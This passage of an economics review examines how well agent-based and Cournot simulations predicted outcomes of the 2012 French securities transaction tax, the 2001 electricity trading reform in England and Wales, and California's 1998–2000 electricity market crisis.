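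Lavička, Lichard and Novotný (2014), in *Sand in the Wheels or Wheels in the Sand?*, used the same four types of agent as Mannaro but varied the number of agents. With 400 agents, sudden price jumps were most common at a tax of about 0.5% on each side of a trade and became rarer at higher rates. With 10,000 agents, jumps became more common overall as the tax rose.

| Model | Market | Effect of the tax on volatility |
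|---|---|---|
| Westerhoff and Dieci, 2006 | Unlimited liquidity | Falls if the tax is low |
| Mannaro and colleagues, 2008 | One market, or two to choose between | Rises |
| Pellizzari and Westerhoff, 2009 | Order book | Unlikely to fall |
| Pellizzari and Westerhoff, 2009 | Dealer | May fall |
| Fricke and Lux, 2013 | Order book | Rises, then falls at higher rates |
| Lavička and colleagues, 2014 | All orders matched once a day | Falls, then rises at higher rates |

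### What happened to trading and volatility

Because the tax covered only some of the shares on the exchange, researchers could use the others to estimate what would have happened without it. *The impact of the French securities transaction tax on market liquidity* compares the taxed shares with those of smaller French firms and of foreign firms on Euronext, the exchange that includes Paris. It finds that trading fell, but finds no significant effect on volatility or on measures of liquidity such as how far a trade moves the price. The results were similar with German shares as the control group. Coelho, who used large Dutch and Belgian companies as the control group, also found no clear change in volatility.

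Becchetti, Ferrari and Trenta disagree. In *The impact of the French Tobin tax*, they report that price swings within the day became smaller. But they also found that trading fell by a similar proportion in small French companies that were exempt from the tax, so something else may have affected French shares at the time.

A null result in noisy data does not rule out a modest effect. Most studies measured volatility within the day, where a tax that exempts day trading should matter least. Eichfelder and colleagues looked at longer periods and found no significant change in weekly volatility in their main analysis, but a fall of about 10% in a monthly measure. Of the earlier predictions, Pellizzari and Westerhoff's for an order book fits best, since the tax did little to stabilize prices. But the loss of liquidity behind their prediction did not appear.

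The estimated fall in trading depends on the baseline. Coelho estimates that trading on the exchange fell by 24% in the first month, relative to the control group. Eichfelder and colleagues compared 105 taxed stocks with 102 similar British and German ones. With June and July as the baseline, trading was 23% lower in August and about 10% lower in September and October.

But investors had known about the tax since the National Assembly passed it on 14 March. Eichfelder and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the four months before that date as the baseline. Trading in the taxed stocks was 7% above normal between the vote and the start of the tax, and 15% below normal in August. From September to December, it was not statistically significantly below normal. In a separate test, they found a rise of about 13% in the second half of July. Much of the apparent collapse in August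 therefore occurred because investors had traded early. Trading in less liquid stocks may have fallen lastingly by around 10%, but that estimate is imprecise.

### How traders avoided the tax

Coelho estimated the avoidance channels separately by comparing France with Italy, which introduced its own tax in March 2013. Italy taxed over-the-counter trades, which dealers arrange privately, at about twice the rate for exchange trades. It also planned to tax derivatives. France taxed both kinds of trade at the same rate and did not tax most derivatives.

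| Response | Country | Coelho's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trading on the exchange before the tax began | France | 6 points of the 24% fall |
| Trading less on the exchange in the longer run | France | 18 points of the 24% fall |
| Trading over the counter before the tax began | France | A 45% fall, gone by September |
| Moving from over-the-counter trading to exchanges | Italy | 45% to 85% of over-the-counter trading |
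| Switching to derivatives | Italy | A further 20.6% fall in exchange trading |

The figure for derivatives is the least certain. It covers contracts for difference, in which one party pays the other the change in a share's price and neither has to own the share. Nobody had to report these contracts, so Coelho could not count them. Coelho instead based the estimate on a second fall in Italian share trading around June 2013, when newspapers reported that the government had postponed the derivatives tax. Coelho argues that the news drew attention to the loophole, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

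The lasting decline of 18 points is also doubtful because Coelho measured it from June, when, according to Eichfelder and colleagues, investors were already trading more than usual to get ahead of the tax. This probably explains part of the difference between the two studies, though a 7% excess in trading is too small to explain all of it.

Coelho found little sign that trading moved abroad. The tax exempted US-traded certificates representing French shares until December 2012, but trading did not shift significantly toward them.

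The French government had expected the tax to raise €530 million from August to December 2012, but it received about €250 million. Coelho attributes €166 million of the €280 million shortfall, or 59%, to traders' responses. That share is probably too high, because the calculation assumes exchange trading was 24% lower in all five months, although Coelho estimates the lasting fall at 18%. It also assumes that the official forecast did not allow for changes in behavior.

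Annual revenue remained below the €1.5 billion the government had expected, at between €697 million and €964 million from 2013 to 2017. Eichfelder and colleagues found little lasting loss of trading, so they attribute the gap mainly to exemptions and avoidance. Avoidance is a change in behavior, but if the forecast counted untaxed trades, such as day trades and market makers' purchases, it was too high even if nobody changed their behavior.

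### Why the tax on cancelled orders raised nothing

Researchers estimate that the high-frequency tax raised no revenue. Eichfelder and colleagues explain that it applied only to traders headquartered in France, and only if they changed or cancelled more than 80% of their orders in a day. (Coelho gives the threshold as two-thirds.) A firm could avoid the tax by operating from another country or by staying just under the threshold. Eichfelder and colleagues conclude that it was more a rule about how to organize high-frequency trading than an effective tax.

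Zero revenue could mean that high-frequency traders had changed their behavior a great deal or had not needed to change it at all. Coelho's estimates imply a large change. They include an elasticity of −135 for high-frequency trading, meaning that trading falls by 135 times the percentage rise in its cost. Coelho puts the ordinary cost of a trade at 3% of its value, so a tax of 0.01% raises that cost by a third of a percent. On these estimates, the tax should have reduced high-frequency trading in France by about 45%.

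But Coelho did not observe high-frequency trading separately. The elasticity comes from solving two equations, one for each country, that assume high-frequency traders make up 40% of exchange trading and respond the same way in both. The Italian equation uses a 42.5% fall in exchange trading that does not appear in the data. Coelho infers this fall by assuming that trades arriving from the over-the-counter market hid it. More direct evidence points the other way. Colliard and Hoffmann, whose work Eichfelder and colleagues cite, found no sign that the tax on cancelled orders affected trading.

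### What disagreeing simulations can tell a regulator

In early 2012, a French official could have found a published simulation to support either side of the debate over the tax. Counting the models on each side would not have helped, because they were not independent. Westerhoff, for example, worked on two of the three described here. The models from before 2012 agreed that trading would fall, but this was close to an assumption, because in the models the tax reduces agents' profits and agents who lose money tend to stop trading.

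Pellizzari and Westerhoff made the disagreement over volatility more useful by tracing it to a single assumption. Their comparison showed that a regulator needed to find out who supplies liquidity and whether the tax would drive them away. A regulator couldn't use it to predict whether volatility would rise or fall in Paris. They had chosen their settings to produce realistic patterns in share prices, such as frequent extreme movements, and both of their simulated markets could do so, so a good match to past prices couldn't show which version was right.

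The small set of actions available to agents was a bigger limitation. Pellizzari and Westerhoff's agents can only trade or sit out, and Fricke and Lux acknowledge that theirs can respond to the tax only by not trading. Westerhoff and Dieci's agents, like Mannaro's, can also move to another market. Including that option was reasonable, because a significant amount of trading in Swedish shares had moved to London when Sweden taxed share trades in the 1980s. But France taxed its companies' shares wherever they were traded, so the law had largely closed the only means of avoidance in these models.

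None of the simulated agents could escape the tax by selling before the end of the day or by buying a contract for difference instead of a share. Pellizzari and Westerhoff's agents also couldn't buy before the tax took effect, because the tax rate stayed the same throughout each run. Some of these responses were easy to foresee without a simulation. Eichfelder and colleagues cite a 2012 trading strategy paper in which the bank Credit Suisse expected the French tax to increase the use of derivatives. Investors were already using contracts for difference to avoid Britain's tax on share purchases.

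## The 2001 electricity trading rules in England and Wales

In May 1999, two researchers at London Business School used an agent-based model to predict that a planned reform of electricity trading in England and Wales would raise prices. The government and the regulator expected it to lower them. Prices fell steeply both before and after the reform took effect in March 2001, and economists disagreed about how much of the fall the reform caused.

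### The Pool and its replacement

From 1990, generators sold electricity through a daily auction called the Pool. Each company named a price for each of its power stations. The National Grid Company, which ran the transmission network, ranked these bids from lowest to highest and accepted enough to meet demand in each half-hour of the next day. The highest accepted bid set the price for every generator, a system known as uniform pricing. Generators also received capacity payments, which rose when spare capacity was scarce.

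Nuclear stations and many gas-fired ones bid zero to be sure of running, since they would receive the market price anyway. That left coal-fired stations to set the price, and until 1996 two companies, National Power and PowerGen, controlled almost all of them. According to Bower's *Why Did Electricity Prices Fall in England and Wales?* (2002), the Pool price rose by 40% in the first four years and stayed well above the cost of generation until the Pool ended.

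The New Electricity Trading Arrangements (NETA) replaced the Pool on 27 March 2001. Generators now sold directly to suppliers, the companies that serve homes and businesses, at prices they agreed between themselves. In the last few hours before delivery, National Grid kept the system in balance by accepting offers to produce or use more or less electricity, each at its own price (pay-as-bid pricing). A company that was short of electricity paid a "system buy price" for the difference, and a company with a surplus received a "system sell price". The buy price was usually much higher, so being short was expensive.

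The regulator, later called Ofgem, blamed uniform pricing for some of the Pool's high prices. A large company could bid low for most of its stations, so that they were certain to run, and let a few high bids raise the price for all of them.

Accounts of the official forecast differ. *A Model-Based Comparison of Pool and Bilateral Market Mechanisms for Electricity Trading* (Bower and Bunn, 1999) gives it as a fall of around 10% in wholesale prices. *The New Electricity Trading Arrangements in England and Wales* (2003), by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, gives it as a 10% fall in consumer prices from NETA and other changes together. The second forecast is bolder, because generation made up about half of a household's bill and wholesale prices would have to fall by about 20% to take 10% off it. Ofgem also said in 1999 that NETA would lower prices by 13%. Yet the regulator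 had considered pay-as-bid in 1994 and warned that it "could lead to higher prices".

### Bower and Bunn's learning generators

Each agent in Bower and Bunn's model represents a company that generated electricity in 1998. It has that company's power stations, with estimates of their capacity, reliability and fuel costs. A megawatt-hour (MWh), or a thousand kilowatt-hours, costs about £1 to produce at a nuclear station, £8 at a gas-fired one and £11 to £20 at a coal-fired one. Demand follows the pattern of a typical winter day and falls slightly when the price goes above £75 per MWh.

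An agent knows its own recent bids, sales and profits but nothing about its rivals. It tries to earn more than it did the day before and to sell at least a target share of what its stations can produce. The target stands in for contracts the company has already signed. It is 60% for National Power, PowerGen and Eastern, a third company with coal-fired stations, and 100% for the others. Each morning the agent goes down a list of rules and follows the first one that applies:

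1. If it missed its sales target the day before, it cuts all its bids by a random percentage.
2. If one of its stations sold at a lower price than its others, it raises that station's bid to the next highest of its own bids.
3. If its total profit did not rise, it moves its bids up or down by a random percentage.
4. If it met both goals, it repeats the previous day's decision.

The random changes never exceed 10%. Bower and Bunn simulated 750 trading days under each of four sets of rules, which combined daily or hourly bids with uniform or pay-as-bid pricing. They took their results from the last 250 days, when the agents had had time to learn.

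| Rules | Simulated price per MWh |
|---|---|
| Daily bids, uniform pricing (the Pool) | Lowest of the four |
| Daily bids, pay-as-bid | £97 to £106 |
| Hourly bids, uniform pricing | Higher than in the Pool at peak times |
| Hourly bids, pay-as-bid (NETA) | £28 to £33 in the quietest hour, £223 to £359 in the busiest |

The ranges cover the averages for different groups of generators. They are based on accepted bids, which under pay-as-bid are also the prices generators receive. Under uniform pricing, most bids are a poor guide to the price. The simulated prices are far above the real Pool price, which averaged about £26 in 1997–98, although electricity is more expensive on a winter day than on an average one. Bower and Bunn based their conclusions on the ranking.

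Pay-as-bid raised prices because it weakened the generators with the cheapest electricity. Suppose a coal-fired station will bid £25. A nuclear station that bids zero would still receive £25 under uniform pricing but nothing under pay-as-bid, so its owner has to guess the coal station's bid and stay just below it. An owner who guesses too high loses the sale. In the simulation with daily bids, such mistakes helped the three companies with coal-fired stations increase their share of output from 52% to 55%. With less competition, these companies could bid more.

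Hourly bidding also raised prices. A daily bid has to suit both the middle of the night and the early evening, but generators that could bid separately for each hour charged much more when customers had little choice. Under pay-as-bid, PowerGen's average bid was £33 in the quietest hour and £264 in the busiest.

The agents' second rule probably contributes to the price increase. Under uniform pricing, all of a company's stations receive the same price in any given hour, so the rule has little effect. Under pay-as-bid, it repeatedly raises the company's lower bids toward its higher ones. Real companies might well do this, but Bower and Bunn do not test how much of the increase depends on it.

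The model did reproduce some known behavior. Under uniform pricing, nuclear and gas-fired stations learned to bid close to zero, as they did in the real Pool, although no rule required it. Prices also fell when the large companies had more of their output under contract, as economists had found in practice.

Bower and Bunn made this prediction before the reform and published it again in a journal in July 2000, eight months before the reform took effect. They cautioned that "market prices could still fall, despite RETA", their name for the reform, because the regulator was making National Power and PowerGen sell power stations and new companies were building gas-fired ones. In that case, they said, it would be hard to tell which change had helped.

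### Pay-as-bid against uniform pricing

Theory and evidence from other markets did not settle which auction would be more expensive. Bower and Bunn cited two studies that found no significant difference in price between US Treasury bills sold under the two systems. They doubted that the result applied to electricity, because about forty bidders competed for the bills and none was dominant.

*Why Did British Electricity Prices Fall after 1998?* (Evans and Green, 2003) summarizes a theoretical argument for pay-as-bid by the economist Fabra. When generators collude to keep the price high under uniform pricing, most of them can bid low and still receive the high price, so none gains much by undercutting the others. Under pay-as-bid, each has to bid high to be paid a high price. Any of them can then bid slightly less and sell more at almost the same price, so collusion is harder to sustain.

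Bower and Bunn's agents could not reproduce this effect because they don't observe their rivals' bids, so they can't detect undercutting or retaliate against it. Bower and Bunn suggest that hourly bidding makes tacit collusion easier, but their agents can only drift toward high prices together. The choice between the two systems also came up elsewhere, including in Germany's first onshore wind auctions in 2017.

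### Bunn and Oliveira's model of the balancing market

Bower and Bunn's model left out the balancing market, the part of NETA that worried companies most. In early 2000 a large electricity company prompted a more detailed study, which became Bunn and Oliveira's *Agent-based Simulation* (2001). Their model has 80 power stations, 24 generators and 13 suppliers, and covers 200 simulated winter days. Each day the companies trade first with each other and then with the system operator, which settles any remaining imbalances.

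Each agent chooses among ten mark-ups on recent prices. It estimates how much profit each mark-up would bring and how often the market would accept it, then ranks the mark-ups by the product of the two. It uses the best one about three-quarters of the time and experiments with the others the rest of the time.

| | Simulation | After March 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between buy and sell prices | Wide, with the ordinary market price in between | Wide |
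| System buy price | £17 to £63 in 22 of the 24 hours | Often above £100 in the early months |
| Ordinary market price | £15 to £29 in the same 22 hours | About £18 on average in the early months |
| Electricity traded in the balancing market | About 2% to 4% | 2% to 3% |
| Suppliers' contracts | More profitable to buy too little in advance | Suppliers bought too much |

The wide gap was easy to predict, because the rules were meant to penalize imbalances. The model gave a reasonable idea of ordinary prices outside the busiest hours, but so did the forward prices at which companies were already trading electricity for later delivery. In the two busiest hours, the simulated market price reached £319 and £509. Bunn and Oliveira left those hours out of their later analysis because the model had not reached an equilibrium.

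The low trading volume was less obvious, though Bower and Bunn had expected 1% to 2% based on other commodity markets. The actual figure was around 2% of demand according to a presentation from CEER (2003), the council of European energy regulators, and 2% to 3% according to the National Audit Office.

The result for suppliers surprised the industry. When all suppliers in the model bought only 85% of the electricity they expected to need, their profit outside the busiest hours was about £1.70 per MWh higher than when they bought all of it. When they bought 115%, it was about £12.60 lower. But Bunn and Oliveira set these percentages for the whole group instead of letting each supplier choose, and the gain came from the market price falling when all suppliers bought less. A real supplier that cut back alone would have little effect on the price and would risk paying the system buy price, so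 real suppliers bought more than they needed.

It is also unclear which of these results count as predictions made in advance. Bunn and Oliveira did the work before NETA began, but their article appeared afterward and mentions early NETA prices.

### When prices fell

Wholesale prices fell by about 40% between 1998 and 2002, including more than 20% between the start of NETA and October 2002, according to the National Audit Office. Over the NETA period, prices fell by 18% for industrial and commercial customers but changed little for households.

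Much of the fall in prices came before the reform. In 1999, PowerGen and National Power each sold about 40% of their coal-fired capacity in return for permission to buy supply businesses. The new owners generated more electricity from the stations. In February and March 2000, a year before NETA, forward prices fell by about 20%. Both companies later sold more stations, and by March 2001 eight companies owned the country's coal-fired capacity. New gas-fired stations were also opening.

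Ofgem's factsheet *NETA* (2002) attributes the fall in electricity prices to the reform together with greater competition, ample spare capacity and falling input prices. The last of these is doubtful. Evans and Green estimate that the cost of generating electricity was highest toward the end of the period, because fuel had become more expensive. The National Audit Office concluded that NETA had helped to lower prices, but that nobody could establish by how much.

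The answer mattered because the reform was expensive. Bower puts its direct cost at about £1 billion, compared with about £160 million for the two rounds of power station sales that the regulator had required since 1996.

### Did the new rules lower prices?

Bower, who had helped build the 1999 model, used a regression to separate the causes of price changes from 1990 to March 2002. He compared each month's price with the price a year earlier, and started with a long list of possible explanations, dropping the statistically weakest one at a time. NETA had no significant effect when he counted the capacity payments that generators had received in the Pool, which NETA abolished, as part of the Pool price. The results appeared to support the model only when he left these payments out. Day-ahead prices under NETA were then £3.89 per MWh higher than the Pool's auction price, with other causes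 accounted for. The wider spread of coal ownership had lowered the auction price by about £7 per MWh.

This regression can measure an effect of NETA only from April 2001, so it attributes any changes that generators made in anticipation to other factors.

Evans and Green looked for such an early change in monthly data from April 1996 to September 2002. They related the mark-up, the share of the price above generation cost, to ownership concentration, spare capacity and the new rules. When they assumed that NETA took effect in April 2001, they found no effect, as Bower had. But the mark-up had dropped suddenly in October 2000, and when they assumed that the effect began then, their explanation of the mark-up changed completely.

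| Estimated reduction in the auction price, per MWh | If the effect of NETA began in April 2001 | If it began in October 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Less concentrated ownership | £6.31 | £0.71 |
| More spare capacity | £1.36 | £1.08 |
| NETA | No significant effect | £4.00 |

Electricity is very hard to store, so a rule that starts in April should not directly affect the price in the previous October. Evans and Green suggest that the new rules could have lowered prices early by ending tacit collusion, in which companies keep prices high without an agreement because they fear retaliation if they undercut each other. A company benefits from colluding only if the future profits from high prices outweigh the immediate gain from undercutting. If generators thought they could not sustain high prices under the new rules, they had less future profit to lose by undercutting as the end of the Pool approached.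 The economist Sweeting had found signs of tacit collusion in the late 1990s, in data that stop just before the price drop.

In 2003, Evans and Green leaned toward this explanation, partly because it fitted the data better. Forward prices give it some support. They rose in September 2000 when the government postponed NETA from that autumn to the following March, apparently because traders expected the new rules to lower prices. Bower objects that in February 2001, electricity for April, the first month under NETA, cost £1.00 to £1.50 more than electricity for March. About £1 of that reflected a new transmission charge, so traders seem to have expected no further fall when the rules changed. This weakens the claim that NETA itself would lower prices, but it is consistent with collusion having already ended.

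The postponement does not fit the collusion explanation well, however. Generators learned in September that the Pool would last several months longer, which should have made collusion more worthwhile, yet mark-ups fell in October. A simpler explanation is that National Power and PowerGen lost a reason to keep prices high when they finished selling power stations in October 2000, since buyers would pay more for the stations when electricity prices were high. Evans and Green thought that the bids of individual companies might show which explanation was right.

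Two years later, Evans and Green (2005) changed their conclusion in a new paper with the same title. They simulated prices from April 1997 to March 2004 using a supply function model, which calculates what companies would charge given who owned the power stations. If NETA had changed companies' behavior, either in advance or when it took effect, real prices should have fallen relative to the simulated ones, but the relationship between the two did not change. Evans and Green concluded that less concentrated ownership had significantly lowered prices and that the new trading rules had not.

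This fit was made after the event, but it is better evidence on the cause than the regressions. Ownership and the trading rules changed so close together that moving one date by six months reversed the regressions' result.

### Judging the 1999 prediction

As a forecast of prices, the 1999 prediction was wrong, and the official forecast was much closer. But Bower and Bunn were estimating the effect of the trading rules alone, not forecasting what consumers would pay. They said at the time that they had held everything else constant, and they named two developments that could lower prices anyway, both of which happened.

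As a claim about the rules alone, the prediction still did poorly. Bower and Bunn expected a clear price increase, but the later studies found either no effect or a reduction, except for Bower's £3.89 increase, which disappears in the fairer comparison. Most of the later evidence does support Bower and Bunn's broader conclusion that changing the auction would not solve the problem of market power, and that breaking up the large generators might be cheaper and more effective. That conclusion went against the official view.

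The later studies are not quite a fair test of the simulation, though. The model assumed that three companies with coal-fired stations would keep their 1998 holdings, and it predicted that the new rules would strengthen the market power those companies already had. They had lost much of that power by the time NETA took effect, so finding no effect in 2001 doesn't show what the same rules would have done in 1998. Bower and Bunn knew that sales were coming and recommended their model for studying changes in ownership, but they did not publish a simulation with the stations under new owners, which would have been closer to the market in which the rules took effect.

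## California's electricity market, 1998 to 2000

California opened its wholesale electricity market in April 1998. One month earlier, in *An Empirical Analysis of the Potential for Market Power in California's Electricity Industry*, Borenstein and Bushnell (1998) had predicted that large generators would have considerable market power when demand was high, meaning they could raise the price by holding back output. Borenstein and Bushnell also simulated the market with the power stations under new owners, which Bower and Bunn had not done for England and Wales.

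### A market with frozen retail prices

Before the reform, three regulated utilities generated, transmitted and sold most of the state's electricity. The largest were Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison. Their prices were among the highest in the country, and industrial customers pressed for change. The economist Paul Joskow recounts in *California's Electricity Crisis* (2001) that members of the state's regulatory commission visited England and Wales in 1994 and came home wanting a similar system.

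A 1996 state law created California's electricity market. A new Power Exchange ran a daily uniform-price auction for each hour of the next day, and an Independent System Operator ran the grid and a smaller real-time market. The utilities had to buy their customers' power through these markets. PG&E and Edison also had to sell at least half of their fossil-fuel plants in the state.

The law froze retail prices for up to four years. Everyone expected wholesale power to cost less than the frozen retail price, so the utilities were to keep the difference and use it to pay off old investments. According to Joskow, nobody raised the possibility that wholesale prices would exceed retail prices. The freeze also meant customers had no reason to use less electricity when the wholesale price rose.

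### The Borenstein-Bushnell simulation

Borenstein and Bushnell used a Cournot model with a fringe of firms that take the price as given and produce whenever it covers their costs. They calculated each plant's cost from its fuel efficiency, forecast fuel prices and maintenance costs, and reduced its capacity to allow for breakdowns. They assumed average river flows and limited imports to what the transmission lines could carry. Demand followed the hourly pattern of 1995, scaled up to a forecast for 2001. They used a computer to find the equilibrium by repeatedly setting each large firm's output to the most profitable level given the others' output.

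The figures below come from the journal version, Borenstein and Bushnell (1999), and assume that the utilities still own their plants. The competitive price is the model's price when every firm acts as if it cannot affect the price.

| Month | Busiest hour, competitive price per MWh | Busiest hour, Cournot price | 150th-busiest hour, competitive price | 150th-busiest hour, Cournot price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
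| March | $26.69 | $58.35 | $25.95 | $27.45 |
| June | $30.44 | $419.95 | $26.18 | $27.45 |
| September | $124.88 | $4,829.20 | $33.93 | $932.17 |
| December | $34.01 | $421.22 | $28.73 | $150.88 |

In June's busiest hour, the Cournot price was almost 14 times the competitive price, but by the 150th-busiest hour the two were nearly equal. When demand is moderate, a firm that holds back output loses sales to rivals with spare capacity. Near the peak, rivals are already producing all they can, so holding back output raises the price until customers use less. The price gap lasted longer in September because there was less hydroelectric power relative to demand.

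These prices are based on a demand elasticity of 0.1, which means that a 10% rise in price reduces consumption by about 1%. With an elasticity of 0.4, the peak price was only $58.17 in June and $89.60 in September. With an elasticity of 1, it was within $2 of the competitive price in both months.

The simulated prices also depended on the shape of the demand curve. In the main version, a 1% price increase reduces demand by the same percentage at every price. When Borenstein and Bushnell used a straight-line demand curve, on which that percentage grows as the price rises, September's peak price fell from $4,829.20 to $178.12. The highest simulated prices are therefore useful as a warning about certain hours, but not as estimates. They also could not have occurred, because the market opened with a price cap of $250.

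Selling the plants lowered simulated prices sharply. The journal version includes a case based on sales announced in 1998, in which PG&E's thermal capacity falls from 8,083 megawatts (MW) to 782 and Edison's from 12,314 to 1,378. June's peak price falls to $32.07 and September's to $186.13. The 1998 abstract said that river flows and demand elasticity affected prices more than the proposed sales would. The published tables don't support this for river flows in September. A wetter year lowers that month's peak price by about a third, while even a partial sale lowers it by more than 90%. The 1999 abstract omits this comparison.

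The warning about high-demand hours counts as a prior prediction because it appeared before the market opened. The case with new owners came out in September 1999, more than a year after the opening.

### When the price exceeded cost

In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2002), Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak measured market power by estimating what the price would have been in every hour from June 1998 to October 2000 if all firms had taken it as given. They started with actual demand, subtracted the output of nuclear and hydroelectric plants, and used suppliers' bids to estimate how much power would have come from other states at a lower price. They then found the cost of the most expensive gas-fired plant needed to meet the remaining demand, averaged over 100 random patterns of breakdowns. They counted the gap between this cost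 and the Power Exchange price as market power.

In an earlier paper, *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, the same three economists found that market power had raised the cost of wholesale power by about 16% in the period up to September 1999. Most of the increase came in high-demand hours, which tend to fall between July and September. The simulation had correctly predicted a problem in high-demand hours but apparently got the season wrong, since its 1999 abstract emphasizes fall and early winter.

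The simulation looks more accurate when compared with a longer record. Borenstein and Bushnell simulated only four months of the year, which did not include July or August. Across all the hours they simulated, market power was greatest in September, followed by December, June and March. Market power in the actual markets followed the same order in 1998 and 1999.

| Share of wholesale cost due to market power | March | June | September | December |
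|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Market not yet open | −51% | 33% | 17% |
| 1999 | −7% | 5% | 16% | 9% |
| 2000 | −6% | 63% | 36% | Not measured |

A negative figure means the price was below the estimated cost, which could happen when the grid operator paid plants separately to run for reliability. Borenstein and colleagues give little weight to June 1998, when the market was new and many plants were changing hands.

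The simulation's prediction for fall was right in 1999 but not in 1998. Market power accounted for 5% of costs in October 1998 and none in November, but for 31% and 26% in the same months of 1999, the highest shares that year. The earlier paper's data ended just before that increase. Market power was less of a problem in early winter than the simulation suggested. Its average share of costs from December to April was about 2%, not statistically distinguishable from zero.

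The predicted prices were somewhat too high. With the plants under new owners, the simulated price is at least $58 in September's 300 busiest hours, which implies a monthly average of at least $38. The actual September average was about $34 in both 1998 and 1999, though the simulation used a demand forecast for 2001.

The simulation that assumed PG&E and Edison still owned their old plants was wrong about which firms would hold back output. PG&E and Edison were the largest buyers of electricity, so they wanted low prices. The five companies that had bought most of the gas-fired plants (AES, Reliant, Duke, Southern and Dynegy) gained from high prices. Each had between 16% and 22% of the state's fossil-fuel capacity.

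### The crisis of 2000

Wholesale prices averaged $31 from 1998 to May 2000 and $141 in the following summer and fall. Borenstein and colleagues divide spending on wholesale power from June to October of each year into three parts.

| Millions of dollars | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of producing the power at competitive levels | 715 | 950 | 2,428 |
| Profit that cheaper plants would earn under competition | 532 | 708 | 2,101 |
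| Market power | 425 | 382 | 4,448 |
| Total | 1,672 | 2,041 | 8,977 |

The middle row rises with fuel prices because the most expensive plant in use sets the price paid to every plant. Market power accounts for 59% of the increase between 1999 and 2000, but even a perfectly competitive market would have cost more than twice as much in 2000 as in 1999.

Natural gas had become much more expensive, and so had the nitrogen oxide permits that plants around Los Angeles had to hold. The permits had cost little in 1998 and 1999. They raised costs most at old, inefficient plants, which emit the most and are the last to start when demand is high.

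A drought raised prices further in 2000 by reducing the supply of hydroelectric power. Average imports in late summer fell from 6,764 MW in 1999 to 3,627 MW in 2000, and California's own fossil-fuel plants had to supply 10,007 MW, up from 5,690 MW, although total demand had risen by only 6%. The table cannot show the drought as a separate cause because it both raised the competitive price, by bringing expensive plants into use, and increased market power, by leaving fewer rivals with spare capacity. Removing either the drought or the market power would have lowered prices by more than a simple division of the bill suggests.

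Borenstein and colleagues found that firms behaved in 2000 much as they had in earlier years during hours when demand for their plants was equally high. There were many more of these high-demand hours in 2000, and because costs were also higher, a similar percentage mark-up produced a much larger profit.

Puller (2007), in *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market*, tested the Cournot assumption by simulating the price between 5 and 6 p.m. each day from the market's opening until late 2000, using the actual owners and their fuel and permit costs. Actual prices averaged $16.22 above the competitive level and about $52 below what the five firms could have charged by acting as a single seller. They were only $3.28 away from the Cournot level on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. From June to August 2000, prices were significantly above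 the Cournot level, though still far below that of a single seller.

Puller made this fit afterwards, using data from the same period to estimate the supply from other producers. But it suggests that Borenstein and Bushnell modeled behavior correctly and that their inputs were out of date by 2000. They had assumed that gas in California would cost between $2.31 and $2.69 per thousand cubic feet, and their competitive price for most hours in June was below $27. Borenstein and colleagues estimated that the competitive price in June 2000 averaged $53.59.

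The simulation also did not cover the freeze on most customers' retail prices, which turned high wholesale prices into a financial collapse. PG&E and Edison had to sell power for much less than they paid for it. Both were effectively insolvent by January 2001, and the state spent about $10 billion on electricity over the next eight months. In 1998, Borenstein and Bushnell had written that their results did not suggest deregulation would be a mistake. Joskow notes that many analysts had expected problems, but nobody had predicted anything so serious.

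### Do competitive benchmarks overstate market power?

Timothy Brennan (2003), in *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power*, argued that a price above running costs does not prove market power, because plants also have to recover the cost of building them. In Brennan's example, a 100 MW plant costs $30 per MWh to run and $7.65 million a year to build and maintain. If demand reaches the industry's capacity for only 450 hours a year, the plant has to earn $170 per MWh above its running cost in those hours. The competitive price is then $200 per MWh, but a researcher who looked only at running costs would attribute $170 of it to market power. Brennan warned that no company would build plants for peak demand if regulators capped prices at running costs.

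The argument is correct for hours when every plant is running at full capacity, but it does not justify a price above running cost when a firm has a plant that could profitably produce more. Brennan therefore proposed looking for withheld output instead of high prices.

In about 38% of the cases Puller examined, firms left capacity unused in plants that were already running, even though the price was more than $10 per MWh above the cost of using it. In about 22% of cases, the margin was more than $30. A firm that took the price as given would have used that capacity. Start-up costs can't explain why these firms didn't, because the plants had already started.

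The exact size of the market-power estimate is less certain. Borenstein and colleagues used average breakdown rates because a firm can schedule maintenance strategically. As a result, they would count an unusually high number of genuine breakdowns as market power. They also acknowledge that the estimate includes the effects of confusion and badly designed rules. But several of their assumptions lower the estimate, such as treating all out-of-state suppliers as competitive.

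### The effect of contract commitments

Two restructured markets in the eastern United States had no comparable crisis, although both looked less competitive than California's. Economists often measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. In 1999 this sum was about 620 in California, 850 in New England and nearly 1,400 in PJM, a market centered on Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland.

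Bushnell, Mansur and Saravia (2007), in *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition*, attribute the difference to how much electricity generators had already promised to sell at fixed prices. In PJM, the utilities had kept their power stations and still had to supply their retail customers. In New England, many had sold their stations but signed long-term contracts to buy power, often from the new owners. California's utilities had almost no such contracts. Other researchers have blamed the state's regulators for this.

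A firm gains from a higher wholesale price only on the output it has not already promised. In a Cournot equilibrium, this gives

price − cost of one more unit = (output − commitments) × fall in price when the firm sells one more unit

The two firms in the first section's example each produce 12 units, and the price is 16. If each has promised to sell 6 units at a fixed price, each produces 14 and the price falls to 12. If each has promised to sell 18, neither gains from a higher price, and the price falls to 4, the cost of producing a unit.

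Bushnell and colleagues simulated each market for every hour from June to September 1999. The table shows average prices per MWh between 11 a.m. and 8 p.m. on weekdays.

| | California | New England | PJM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated level of commitments | About zero | 50% | 85% |
| Actual price | $43.15 | $55.05 | $97.31 |
| Competitive price | $35.01 | $41.72 | $35.08 |
| Cournot price with commitments | $45.17 | $54.63 | $87.05 |
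| Cournot price without commitments | $45.17 | $280.47 | $1,000 |

The simulated PJM price was at the $1,000 cap in all of these hours when the model left out commitments. With commitments included, the simulated Cournot price was close to the actual average price in all three markets.

The Cournot model matched average prices better than it matched prices in an ordinary hour. In PJM the median actual price was $33.17, close to the competitive median of $33.27, while the Cournot median was $36.00. The Cournot model did better on average because it reproduced the few hours with very high prices. When Bushnell and colleagues included nights and weekends in California, the Cournot model did little better than the competitive model, and its average price was further from the actual average.

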